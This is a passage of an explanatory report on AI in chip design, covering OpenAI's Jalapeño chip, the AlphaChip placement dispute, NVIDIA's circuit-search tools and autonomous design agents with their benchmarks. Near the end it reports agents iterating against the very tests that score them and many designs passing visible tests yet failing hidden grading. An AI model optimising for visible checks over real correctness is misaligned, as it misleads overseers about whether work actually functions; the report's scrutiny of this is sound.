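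ServeTheHome also reports a 56% gain on a BF16 multiply, a multiplication of two numbers in a common 16-bit format. It lists this among improvements in power, performance and area over a human baseline, but doesn't specify which of the three improved by 56% or whether the figure combines them. If the gain was in area, and these multipliers accounted for the entire 10% saving in the matrix engine, they would originally have filled about 18% of the engine. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish that the figure refers to area. Whatever it measures, the gain applies to one small circuit, not the whole chip.

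Brockman said that the team gave its models "components that humans have already optimized" and spent large amounts of computing on improving them further. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) describes this as a search for better combinations of parameters, but Brockman described it more broadly, saying that the model came up with its own optimisations. The article attributes his account to an interview with Business Insider, but his words come from the OpenAI podcast of 13 October 2025, which OpenAI promoted in its announcement of the Broadcom partnership.

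He did not think any of these optimisations were beyond human designers. Experts who looked at them afterwards usually said the idea had been on their list, but so far down that they would have needed another month to reach it. As a deadline with Broadcom approached, the team chose to postpone examining the optimisations so that the model could continue. The model therefore did at least part of this work without people checking it as it went, but people had chosen the components and produced the designs that it started from.

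AI also shortened the cycle of changing, measuring and verifying a design. The team used an internal OpenAI model with XLS, a language for describing hardware at a higher level than ordinary RTL. At Hot Chips, the designers said that they had not known the full specification at the start and had refined it by repeatedly simulating workloads, changing the RTL and checking the physical results. Faster cycles let architects postpone some decisions and test more of them. This may be AI's largest influence on Jalapeño's architecture so far, although OpenAI has not published how many cycles it ran or how much time AI saved in each.

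The third contribution came after the hardware design, in writing kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as attention on a particular chip. For selected parts of one model, AI-generated kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by OpenAI's experts. Codex and a newer model, GPT-Astra, also helped the team achieve high performance within two months on three models that were not in the original production plan. Shan and colleagues report that people were closely involved in the early kernels and much less so in later ones.

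### Nine months or sixteen?

OpenAI counts nine months from the first RTL to the tape-out in November 2025, so the RTL began in about February 2025. Shan and colleagues count 16 months from the first hiring to the same tape-out. On the podcast, Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both said that the project had been running for about 18 months by October 2025, which would make it roughly 19 months by tape-out.

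| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Work begins, by Brockman's and Altman's count |
| Mid-2024 | First hiring |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept |
| About February 2025 | First RTL |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| August 2026 | First detailed results, from the A0 version, with B0 in the factory |
| End of 2026 | Planned first deployment |
| Late 2027 | Most of the scheduled output |

The shorter count leaves out most of the decisions described in this section. OpenAI hired its architects, settled on inference and produced the architecture concept between mid-2024 and February 2025, before the count begins. The count also leaves out Broadcom's experience with earlier chips, although Brockman said that OpenAI could not have built its own chip "from a total standstill" without Broadcom. It also excludes everything after tape-out. OpenAI wrote in a summary line of its June 2026 announcement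 that the chip went "from design to production in nine months", but the text below it correctly gives tape-out as the end point.

Roach (2026) reports in *'This is how AI should be used'* that OpenAI halved the typical development time. That is about right for the period from RTL to tape-out, but nobody has published an estimate of how much of the saving came from AI. OpenAI also had plenty of money, an experienced partner and no older products to remain compatible with. Shan and colleagues credit pragmatic design decisions and a strong team as well. All About Circuits reported that Brockman later told CNBC the time saved by the models "was very surprising to us", which suggests that it was substantial.

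Production will start small. When Altman announced the partnership, he spoke of deploying 10 gigawatts of the systems, starting in late 2026. By August, OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of systems in place that year, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). The next goal is 100 megawatts, or 1% of the planned 10 gigawatts, according to Shan and colleagues. A host rack and its accelerator rack together hold 128 chips and need about 160 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would power around 80,000 chips.

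### Could models choose the architecture?

The history of design software is a reason to expect they will. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher interviewed by Tom's Hardware, points out that people once regarded routing wires as a distinctly human skill and logic synthesis as too abstract to automate. Software now does both. Borivoje Nikolić of Berkeley adds that when engineers move a design to a new manufacturing process, they tend to assume its old structure is still close to the best. AI may not make that assumption.

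Most of the necessary parts also exist. OpenAI has records of its traffic, an accurate simulator, and models that can write kernels for hardware that was not in their training data. Agents like those in CHIA can turn an architectural idea into RTL and measure the result. A company could connect these, have an agent propose hundreds of architectures, and keep the best. Brockman's remark that the models had found nothing beyond the reach of human designers is more than a year old, and OpenAI's models have improved a great deal since.

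Markov himself objects that someone still has to define "best". If engineers ask a model for the best AI chip without defining that precisely, they will have to correct one unwanted result after another. People set the goal in the cache-policy work and in CHIA's module example. The goal for Jalapeño depended on OpenAI's shortage of electricity and its expectation that agents would become a large part of demand.

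A model with access to a company's accounts, contracts and research plans could propose what chip to build, but it would be harder to test whether its proposals are any good. A forecast of demand in 2029 can't be checked until 2029. Asking a current model to choose a chip for 2025 as if it were still 2022 would not help much, since it has probably read about which designs succeeded. But human architects also have short track records, so a company might accept a model's choice because it was quick and looked about as sound as theirs.

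When OpenAI forecasts its workload, it is also partly deciding its own future, because it chooses which models to train. A chip built for 4-bit arithmetic or a certain context size makes some research directions cheaper than others. Delegating the architecture to an AI system would therefore give that system influence over research and billions of dollars of spending. Companies will probably delegate narrower choices first, such as the size of the matrix engine or the amount of cache for an agreed workload and budget. Those choices take up much of an architecture team's time. Only a few people are needed to choose the workload and decide how flexible to make the chip, so executives have little reason to delegate those decisions just to save labour.

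## Searching for better layouts and circuits

Once people have decided what a chip should do, software can score many of the remaining design tasks. It can measure how much wire a layout needs or how much area an adder takes, change the design and measure again. Design tools have worked this way since the 1980s. Machine learning has added programs that apply what they learned on earlier chips to new ones. The best known, Google's AlphaChip, has caused a long argument about whether such programs beat the older methods.

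### Macro placement as an optimisation problem

Macros are pre-designed components, mostly memories, that are much larger than standard cells. One block of an AI chip, such as a memory controller, may contain a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells. Engineers or software position the macros first, and the standard cells then fill the space between them. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) reports that engineers spend months adjusting these positions and wait up to 72 hours for design tools to evaluate each layout. Placing 1,000 items on a grid of 1,000 squares allows more than 10^2,500 arrangements, compared with about 10^360 positions in the game of Go.

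A program that tries thousands of layouts cannot wait 72 hours for each result. It uses a proxy cost, a quick estimate with three ingredients:

- Wirelength. For each group of points that a wire has to connect, the program takes half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around them. If the points are at (1, 2), (4, 3) and (2, 7), the rectangle is 3 wide and 5 high, so the estimate is 8.
- Density. The program calculates how full each grid square is and averages the fullest tenth.
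- Congestion. It assumes simple routes, such as L-shapes, for the wires, adds up how much of the wiring space they take in each square, and averages the worst squares.

It then combines them:

proxy cost = wirelength + d × density + c × congestion

The weights d and c set how much density and congestion count. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues reconstructed the exact definitions partly by reverse-engineering Google's software (*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, 2023).

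Short wires generally save power and time, but placing components too close together leaves too little room for the wires. *MaskPlace* (2022), which describes another learned placement method, tests this tradeoff. As the researchers tightened the limit on congestion, wirelength rose, and beyond a certain point the program could hardly meet the limit.

### How simulated annealing searches

Simulated annealing, the placement method from the 1980s, needs no training. For macros it works as follows:

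1. The program starts with a crude layout, for example with the macros in a spiral around the edge.
2. It makes a random change, such as swapping two macros, moving one or flipping it.
3. It recalculates the proxy cost. If the cost has fallen, it keeps the change. If the cost has risen by an amount Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is called the temperature.
4. It lowers T slightly and goes back to step 2.

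Accepting some bad changes lets the program escape from layouts that no single change can improve. It accepts 37% of changes that add 0.005 to the cost when T is 0.005, but less than 1% of them once T has dropped to 0.001.

Cheng's group later strengthened the method in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), first posted in 2023 and heavily revised before a journal accepted it in December 2025. The stronger version runs 80 copies of the search at once. Nine times during the run, the program picks the eight best layouts and copies them over the rest. On the smallest test design, which has 133 macros, each copy of the search makes about 48 million changes. The search starts from scratch for each new chip.

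### How AlphaChip searches

AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher reward. Google's researchers first described it in a preprint, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020), in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and published the full version in *Nature* a year later. It lays out a block in these steps:

1. Conventional software groups the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the block into a grid, on average about 30 squares by 30.
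2. The network takes the macros one by one, largest first. It reads the netlist and the positions chosen so far, and assigns a probability to each square.
3. A filter removes the squares where the macro would overlap another or make the area too full. The program picks one of the remaining squares according to the probabilities.
4. After the last macro, a second program places the clusters as if springs connected them.
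5. The program calculates the proxy cost. The reward is the negative of this cost, and every earlier step earns zero.
6. A training algorithm adjusts the network to make choices that led to better layouts more likely, and the process starts again.

The researchers pre-trained the network for 48 hours on 20 blocks from Google's TPU accelerators, then trained it for up to six more hours on each new block. The more blocks it had been trained on, the faster it found good layouts for new ones.

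### The dispute over AlphaChip

The *Nature* paper compared AlphaChip's layouts for five TPU blocks with those made by Google's engineers and by RePlAce, an academic program that treats components as electric charges that repel each other. Three of RePlAce's layouts were unusable because signals arrived too late or wires were too crowded. All of AlphaChip's were usable, and the paper called them "superior or comparable" to the engineers' in all key metrics.

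The detailed results are more mixed. On the second block, AlphaChip's layout used 16% less area and 12% less power than the engineers' layout, and its slowest path was 59 picoseconds late, compared with 75 for theirs. But its total lateness across all late paths was 170 nanoseconds, compared with 98 for the engineers' layout. AlphaChip's slowest path was better on all five blocks, its power was lower on three, and its total lateness was worse on three.

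Outsiders could not repeat the tests because Google kept the TPU blocks confidential. In their 2023 assessment, Cheng and colleagues therefore ran Google's released code on open designs. Simulated annealing reached a lower proxy cost than Google's method on four of six modern test cases and on all 17 older ones. On the larger modern designs, human experts produced better final layouts than Google's method. They also found that the code relied on starting positions from commercial design software, which the *Nature* paper had not mentioned. Uninformative starting positions made the wires 7–10% longer.

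In *The False Dawn*, Igor Markov (2023) combined this assessment with an unpublished one from inside Google and concluded that the method lagged behind human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software, and was slower. He also alleged that the paper involved questionable research practices, which its authors deny. A revised version of Markov's critique, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024.

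Meanwhile, *Nature* had investigated the paper and sent it for another review. In September 2024 the journal kept the paper and published an addendum. The addendum disclosed the use of coordinates from commercial software, according to the encyclopedia article *AlphaChip (controversy)*. On the same day, Google released a trained version of the network and named it AlphaChip, as Google DeepMind announced in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*.

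Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied to their critics two months later in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). The paper objected that Cheng's group had skipped pre-training, the method's main advantage. It also said the group had used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, stopped training too early, and tested on 45- and 12-nanometre designs without adjusting the cost weights to suit them. Goldie's team left out the starting positions on one TPU block and saw no loss of quality. The paper added that Markov had co-written the unpublished evaluation without saying so, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools.

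Google's strongest evidence for AlphaChip came from its own chips. Engineers used 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the next generation. In a 2020 test on 20 TPU blocks, engineers ranked layouts without knowing where they came from. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied, and it came first more often than the human experts. Google cannot name the programs because the vendors' licences forbid public comparisons.

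In their updated assessment, Cheng and colleagues answered most of the technical objections by using Google's pre-trained network, 256 processes to collect training data, twice the recommended training and several 7-nanometre designs. Across nine combinations of design and manufacturing process, simulated annealing had the lower proxy cost in six and the shorter final wires in seven, while AlphaChip had less total lateness in six. On one design, AlphaChip needed 24 times as much computing. They no longer found that the starting positions made much difference, which supports Google on that point.

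BlackParrot, an open processor design with 220 macros, gave these results on a 7-nanometre academic process:

| Method | Proxy cost | Final wirelength | Total lateness | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.808 | 7.27 m | 425 ns | 10 hours |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.908 | 8.88 m | 1,449 ns | 58 hours |
| RePlAce | 1.145 | 6.72 m | 590 ns | 12 minutes |
| Human expert | 1.186 | 6.52 m | 357 ns | Under 12 hours |

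Of the four, the human expert had the worst proxy cost but the best final layout. Cadence's commercial placer, which took about 40 minutes, did better still, with 6.10 metres of wire and 240 nanoseconds of lateness. Across the six versions of the two largest designs, Cadence's placer always produced shorter wires than the experts, but the experts had less total lateness in four. So even the critics' results don't suggest that macro placement depends heavily on people.

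By 2026, neither side had conceded. Markov maintains that nobody can reproduce the *Nature* results without Google's private data, according to DCD's *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful published reproduction by outsiders, but Goldie and colleagues point to a replication by another team at Google. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a chip-design start-up, Ricursive Intelligence.

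Each side's results could hold for the designs it tested. A network trained on 20 TPU blocks may well do better on the next TPU than on an unrelated processor. The public evidence does not support the broader claim that reinforcement learning places macros better than well-implemented older methods. Google could resolve much of the disagreement by releasing a few old TPU blocks for others to test.

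Competitors are still lowering the proxy cost. In a 2026 contest run by the trading firm Hudson River Trading and the start-up Partcl, the winner averaged 0.9507 on a set of old IBM designs, according to naveenvenkat's *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*. RePlAce averaged about 1.46 on the IBM designs in the 2023 assessment. If both used the same scoring, the winner's proxy cost was about a third lower. A lower proxy cost doesn't guarantee a better chip, as the BlackParrot results show.

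### Cells, adders and a multiplier

Smaller circuits suit automated search better, because software can measure the real result quickly. When NVIDIA moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw a library of 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells. Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, says this used to take eight people about ten months. NVIDIA's program NVCell now does it overnight on one graphics processor.

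NVCell arranges the handful of transistors in a cell, connects them, and then uses reinforcement learning to fix violations of the foundry's geometric rules. In 2022 Dally said that the program could complete 92% of a cell library without errors, and that 12% of the cells were smaller than the human versions.

Replacing 80 person-months with one night is among the largest savings of labour in chip design, but most of that labour required skill and repetition rather than judgment. The foundry's rules already determined whether a cell was legal, and a smaller cell was nearly always better. People still decide which cells the library should contain, how tall the rows should be and how many strengths of each cell to offer, and these decisions affect every chip that uses the library.

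Another NVIDIA program, PrefixRL, designs adders. Adding two 64-bit numbers is difficult because a carry from the lowest bit can change the highest. A prefix adder works out the carries in parallel by merging them in a network of small nodes. Extra nodes can make it faster but also take up area. The program starts from a known network, adds or removes one node at a time, uses design software to build the circuit, and measures its area and delay. Every legal network adds correctly, so the program cannot improve its score by producing a faster circuit that gives wrong answers.

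NVIDIA reported that its best 64-bit adder was 25% smaller than one from a leading commercial tool, at the same delay. Its H100 processor contains nearly 13,000 circuits designed by such methods. Training for 64-bit adders took about 32,000 GPU hours, which only makes sense for a circuit that a company will copy many times. The researchers also repeated the training with different weights for area and delay to produce a range of adders. A designer could then choose among finished circuits instead of guessing the right weights in advance.

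AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system behind ArchAgent's cache policies, can change a circuit's code as well as its structure. Engineers had already heavily optimised an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix engine, but AlphaEvolve found a way to remove some unnecessary bits from it. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU. The gain was modest because, as Google DeepMind acknowledged, the synthesis software used later in the process had independently found the same saving. OpenAI has reported larger savings from its AI-assisted work on Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits.

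In all three cases, people chose which circuit to improve, and the program had an exact way to check each result. AlphaEvolve's task came closest to needing judgment, since a rewritten circuit might be smaller only because it no longer does everything it should. Verification software can rule this out if the original circuit is correct and the new one is required to match it.

### Tuning the commercial tools

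Commercial placement and routing programs have hundreds of settings, such as how tightly to pack cells and how much effort to spend on crowded areas. Engineers used to adjust them by experience, run the tools overnight and check the results. Synopsys introduced DSO.ai in 2020 and Cadence introduced Cerebrus in 2021 to automate this work. Both run many versions of the design flow in parallel, measure power, performance and area, and use the results to choose the next settings. They can also reuse what they learned on an earlier version of a design.

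These products avoid the main weakness of macro placement by proxy cost because they score the design tools' actual output. But each attempt takes hours or days, so they can make perhaps hundreds of attempts, not millions. They are also limited by the tools they tune. Even if a tuner finds the best settings for a placement program, the layout will still be one that the program can produce.

By early 2023, Synopsys had counted 100 commercial tape-outs that used DSO.ai, with power savings of up to 25%. Cadence advertised that Cerebrus gave up to 20% better power, performance and area, and up to ten times the productivity. The tape-out count is good evidence that customers find the product useful. The percentages are less informative, since "up to" describes the best case and the vendors chose the comparisons. A fair test would give an experienced engineer the same amount of computing power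 as the software.

Engineers using a tuner still choose which settings it may change, set the limits it must stay within, and decide when further runs are no longer worth the money. They no longer need to know from experience which setting to try next. A junior engineer with a tuner may now match a senior one at this part of the job.

Zang and colleagues point out that most of these optimisers work within one stage and lack the context to resolve conflicts with other stages, such as RTL that makes a layout hard to route. An engineer who sees the same crowded spot in every layout may ask the RTL team to change the logic, but a placement program will keep moving the macros.

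### Who chooses the weights?

Suppose that layout A has a wirelength of 1.00 and a congestion of 0.60, while layout B has 1.10 and 0.30. Leaving density aside, a congestion weight of 0.2 gives A a score of 1.12 and B a score of 1.16, so A ranks first because lower is better. With a weight of 0.5, A scores 1.30 and B scores 1.25, so B ranks first. The ranking changes at a weight of one third, so the person who sets the weight also determines which layout is chosen.

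Google has given three different pairs of weights for density and congestion. The *Nature* paper gave 0.01 for both, the released code used 1.0 for density and 0.5 for congestion, and Google engineers advised Cheng and colleagues to use 0.5 for both. The group tried all three settings on two of the old IBM designs. The choice changed the layouts, but simulated annealing beat Google's method every time.

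On one of the designs, lowering both weights from 0.5 to 0.01 made the annealing program optimize almost entirely for wirelength. Its estimate of the wirelength fell by 13%, but after another program had placed the individual standard cells, the wires were 11% longer than with the original weights. The likely reason is that the annealing program had packed the clusters so tightly that the cells inside them had to spread out again.

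A company could try to learn the weights from final results. It would produce a few hundred varied layouts, run each through the full design flow, and find the weights that make the proxy cost best predict the results. If a run took a day and the company had licences for 20 at a time, 200 layouts would take ten days. That is practical, and the weights would also work for later blocks on the same process.

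However, changing the weights can only help if the terms being weighted contain the right information. Cheng and colleagues took 30 good layouts of one 7-nanometre design and checked whether a lower proxy cost meant a better result. For any two layouts, the proxy cost correctly predicted which would have the shorter final wires about 70% of the time. For timing on the slowest path, it was right about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Wirelength, density and congestion individually predicted timing almost as poorly, so new weights would probably not help much. The formula would need another term, such as an estimate of the delay along the longest paths.

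Goldie and colleagues criticised an earlier version of this test for using a single old design and leaving out layouts with a high proxy cost. The update uses a newer process but still covers one design and only good layouts, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation. Even so, a company has to choose between good layouts at the end of a project, and the proxy cost is least useful for that choice.

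The problem extends beyond layout. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026), a survey of language models that design and run computing infrastructure, describes the feedback available to such systems in general as a proxy.

Learning from final results also doesn't determine which results are good. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported timing, area, power, wirelength and congestion separately because they thought no single number could measure a layout's quality. On their second block, a manager would have had to decide whether 16% less area justified 72 nanoseconds more total lateness, which engineers would then have had to remove.

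Software could learn this preference from engineers' past choices. Google's blind test produced suitable data: the engineer responsible for each block ranked the anonymous layouts, and seven experts then reviewed the ranking. A model trained on thousands of such rankings could probably predict which layout the engineers would prefer. It would also learn their bad habits, and its predictions might no longer apply after a change in the manufacturing process.

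Some weights could come from prices instead. A chip that draws 1 kilowatt for four years at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour uses about $2,800 of electricity, so cutting its power by 1% saves $28. If a wafer costs $20,000, cutting the area of an 800 mm² die by 1% saves a little over $2 of silicon. At these illustrative prices, a 1% cut in power should count about twelve times as much as a 1% cut in area. Power savings are worth more than this to a company that is short of electricity, and to set the weight it would also have to estimate how long the shortage will last.

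## AI agents that take a digital design from specification to layout

The programs described so far improve one component, using a score that someone chose beforehand. A design agent starts from a written description of a circuit and has to produce working RTL, and in some cases a finished layout. Along the way it makes decisions that engineers used to make, such as how to divide the circuit into modules, which failure to investigate first, and whether to fix a slow path by changing the logic or the layout software's settings.

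Early attempts needed much more human help. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025) describes how, in the Chip-Chat project, an experienced engineer asked a chatbot for the modules of a small processor, debugged them and sent the result for manufacture. In 2023, Chinese researchers generated a processor without a chatbot. It used RISC-V, an open instruction set (the list of commands a processor can carry out). According to *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023), their program worked out the logic from examples of inputs and outputs in under five hours, compared with about 5,000 hours for a human design. The processor ran Linux and performed about as well as Intel's 80486SX, a chip from 1991. But the examples already defined what the processor should do, so the program decided little about what to build.

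Research has grown quickly since then. The survey *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* counts one system of this kind from 2023, 46 from 2025 and another 43 from the first eight months of 2026.

### How a design agent works

A design agent is a language model inside a program called a harness, which lets it edit files, run commands and start copies of itself on smaller tasks. The harness also keeps notes, because a long project does not fit into the amount of text a model can read at once. A typical run goes like this:

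1. The agent reads the specification and writes a proposal that lists the modules, their connections and what happens in each clock cycle.
2. It writes the RTL for each module, along with a testbench, a program that feeds the module inputs and checks its outputs.
3. It runs a simulator and reads the log. If a test fails, it looks for the first wrong signal, edits the code and runs the test again.
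4. It connects the modules and compares the whole design with a reference model.
5. It runs synthesis, placement and routing, reads the timing reports, and changes the RTL or the tool settings if a signal arrives too late.
6. It stops when every check passes or the budget runs out.

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) gives an example of the third step, involving an agent of the same name made by the researchers' start-up, Verkor. While the agent was building a processor, a test program wrote to register 5 when the reference model had written to register 2. The agent converted the recorded signals into a table and wrote a Python script to compare the two sequences of writes. It found that the processor had jumped to the right place in the program but had also carried out an instruction it should have skipped. The logic for discarding instructions after a jump was broken,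 so the agent repaired it and reran the test. An engineer would probably have taken much the same steps, but more slowly.

HORIZON, an agent from NVIDIA's research group, follows a stricter loop, described in *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2026). A person writes one document containing the goal, background knowledge, the tests and the condition for accepting a design. The agent then works alone, saving each version that meets the condition and logging each one that fails. All the human judgment in such a run is in the document and any tests it refers to.

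### A processor from 219 words

In December 2025, Verkor gave the AI agent Design Conductor a 219-word requirements document. Within 12 hours, the agent had produced several versions of a RISC-V processor core, VerCore, each with a finished GDSII layout. The best one ran at 1.48 gigahertz and scored 3,261 on CoreMark, a small benchmark for processor cores. Krishna and colleagues compare this performance to that of an Intel Celeron laptop chip from 2011. As far as they know, no agent had previously taken a complete processor from specification to layout.

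Nobody has manufactured VerCore. The agent laid it out with ASAP7, an academic process design kit for a 7-nanometre process that no factory runs. The Tom's Hardware article *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* points out that the core has no caches and is fairly simple by industry standards.

The document was short, but it settled most of the architecture.

| Subject | What the document specified | What the agent chose |
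|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Basic 32-bit integer instructions and multiplication, with no compressed instructions | The design of the multiplier |
| Structure | Five stages, one instruction at a time, in order, with registers made of flip-flops | How stages pass results to one another, and where to decide branches |
| Goal | The highest CoreMark score, at about 1.6 gigahertz and no more than 1.5 cycles per instruction | How to trade clock speed against cycles |
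| Connections | Two 32-bit cache interfaces, and when signals arrive and leave within a cycle | How to fit the logic into the remaining time |
| Tools | The open-source OpenROAD software and ASAP7 | The scripts |
| Test | Agreement with Spike, a standard RISC-V simulator | The testbenches and most of the test programs |

Several of these lines reflect more expertise than their length suggests. One requires the agent to assume that inputs arrive 70% of the way through a clock cycle. At 1.6 gigahertz a cycle lasts 0.625 nanoseconds, which leaves the core about 0.19 nanoseconds to use an input before the next tick. Someone who had never connected a processor to a cache would probably omit that line, and the agent might then design a core that was too slow once connected to a real cache.

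The limit of 1.5 cycles per instruction mattered even more. Krishna and colleagues found that without it, the agent sometimes built a processor that handled branches much more slowly. With it, the agent added a cycle counter to its tests and checked that it was meeting the target. The researchers presumably learned to include the limit after runs that went badly, so the successful run relied on their earlier judgment even though nobody intervened in it.

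The agent did make some design decisions. When a program branches, a pipelined processor has to throw away instructions it has already fetched. Deciding the branch early wastes one cycle instead of two, but it puts more logic into a single stage and could lower the clock speed. Design Conductor took both versions to layout, measured them and chose the one-cycle version, the same choice the designers of the original MIPS processor made. Human teams can rarely lay out every alternative, so they rely on experience for decisions like this one, which the agent made by measurement.

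The agent was worse at choosing what to try first. Its early designs often passed results between stages along paths that were too long, and it noticed this only after reading the timing reports. Once, after missing a timing target, it started rebuilding the whole pipeline before looking for a simpler cause. It also sometimes treated Verilog, a common language for RTL, like ordinary software, assuming that fewer dependent lines of code would make a faster circuit. It eventually corrected these mistakes using the timing reports, but this took more computing. Krishna and colleagues concluded that experienced architects would still have to guide such systems.

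### An accelerator from a research paper

Some people in the industry objected that the models had probably seen open-source RISC-V cores during training. Verkor's researchers called this specious, but they tested the next version of the agent on something newer. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an accelerator for TurboQuant, a Google method that compresses the data a language model stores about earlier tokens. Google had publicised the method in March 2026, and the researchers knew of no hardware for it.

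The agent received the TurboQuant paper, an existing software version and a prompt of about a page. In 80 hours, it produced a design that has 5,129 arithmetic units and reduces the stored data by a factor of 4.3. It laid the design out for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a reprogrammable chip, at 125 megahertz. The researchers estimate that the design would take up 5.7 mm² in TSMC's 16-nanometre process, but the agent did not produce a layout for that process.

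This is good evidence that the agent can do more than reproduce a public design, even though its training data must have included many of the parts, such as floating-point adders, and it had working software to check its results against. Human engineers also build new accelerators from familiar parts. The lack of a rival TurboQuant chip is a better reason for caution, because nobody can tell whether a good team would have made this one half the size.

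The prompt left more open than VerCore's did. The team asked the agent to consider how to structure the accelerator and what interfaces to give it, though they also described their current thinking. They fixed the target chip, clock speed, number format and number of bits, and told the agent not to handle any errors, which most commercial chips have to do.

One of the agent's tasks clearly required judgment. To save area, the agent used 16-bit arithmetic wherever it could, so the design's results differed slightly from those of the reference software. The prompt did not specify how large a difference was acceptable, so the agent had to trace each one and decide whether it was a fault or an acceptable result of making the circuit smaller. Most were acceptable, but one exposed a poor approximation in the circuit for exponentials, which the agent replaced. The evidence that it decided correctly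 is limited because a shortage of simulation servers restricted the full-model test to a context of 64 tokens.

Krishna and colleagues describe this and three other designs as autonomous, but the prompts they published show that people stepped in along the way:

- For an encryption circuit, they present the different structures on an FPGA and on ASAP7 as the agent's choice. The second prompt had told it that the FPGA structure would be slow on ASAP7 and that it should divide the work into many more stages.
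- For a floating-point adder, they changed the target chip partway through and raised the target speed from 500 to 800 megahertz. The agent reached 896.
- For the TurboQuant accelerator, they changed the timing target after the first version was finished, to see whether the agent could restructure the design. It did.

The fourth design added a feature to an existing network switch. Its prompt was by far the most detailed, specifying even the number of buffers and the order in which they should send data. The agent used less computing on this design than on VerCore, and twelve times as much on the TurboQuant accelerator as on VerCore. The accelerator was also a much bigger job, but the agent probably still has much less searching to do when an engineer has already made the design decisions.

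The new version still had some of the old faults. It proposed complicated RTL changes for problems that a small change to a layout script would have fixed, and it sometimes chose clock speeds that were too high. It could also spend 20 minutes rechecking the answer to a simple question. The researchers found that human review had become the main bottleneck. The only remedy they knew was for designers to think through the power, performance and area limits beforehand.

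### What the benchmarks measure

Verkor chose its own examples, so benchmarks are a useful check. They give very different impressions of how good agents are.

| Benchmark | Task | Size | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDP | Write, repair and test RTL modules | 783 problems in 13 categories | GPT-5.3 in HORIZON: 100% in the nine categories tested |
| AIChipBench, correctness | Write RTL that runs a language model | 12 tasks | Sol 5.6: 61%; Opus 5.5: 56%; Astra 6: 50%; Fable 5.1: 48% |
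| AIChipBench, optimisation | Make a correct design at least 5% faster with at most 2% more area | 4 designs | Fable 5.1: 48%; Sol 5.6: 39%; Astra 6: 32%; Opus 5.5: 29% |
| PDAGENT-BENCH | Answer questions about layout and write scripts for layout tools | 353 tasks | GPT-5.5: 42–46% of placement-and-routing scripts correct at the first attempt |
| OpenLayout-Bench | Write scripts for individual layout steps | Two commercial layout tools | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 19% alone, 80–84% with engineers' notes |

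CVDP is NVIDIA's collection of hardware-design problems. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026) reports that 617 can be answered from a single prompt and 166 are meant for agents. In March, *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) described frontier models' scores as relatively low. By June, HORIZON had solved every problem in the nine categories that involve writing code or tests. Scores on another benchmark, ChipBench, rose just as fast. In January, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that Claude 4.5 Opus could solve only 31% of its Verilog-writing problems. HORIZON also reached 100% there, counting one task whose specification contradicted its own test.

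HORIZON solved only 3% of CVDP's code-completion problems in its first round and needed 82 rounds to solve them all. In every round it could run the tests that determined its score, so it could keep revising its answers until they passed. Its developers do not claim to have solved hardware design.

In *AIChipBench*, published in November 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues asked four agents to write RTL for accelerators that run small versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama, and collected 9,136 attempts. The benchmark keeps its final tests hidden. The accelerators are hard to test because they store data that later steps will use. If the next module is busy for a few cycles and a cache saves the same result twice, the current token is still correct, and the error appears only when a later step reads the extra entry. In a small example the researchers built, the stored data went wrong at step 2, but the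 chosen token did not go wrong until step 6.

On the correctness tasks, 148 designs passed all the tests the agents could see but failed the final grading. The researchers then retested 69 accepted designs with new inputs and conditions, and 45 failed at least once within the 32 steps their original tests had covered. The designs got 96% of the new test sequences exactly right, but even a rare fault in a manufactured chip can force a respin.

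Three reference designs passed all of the same retesting. An engineer wrote one by hand, and for the other two an engineer reviewed, edited and integrated parts drafted by an agent. This is some of the best public evidence that human work still improves correctness, but the comparison isn't controlled because the engineers didn't face the agents' limits on time and computing.

### Missing skill, vague specifications and poor handoffs

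Some failures happen because the agents lack skill. More than a third of the optimisation attempts in AIChipBench ended without a correct design, although all of them started from one. In one attempt, the agent used up its budget and left a design that was wrong and 5% slower than the original.

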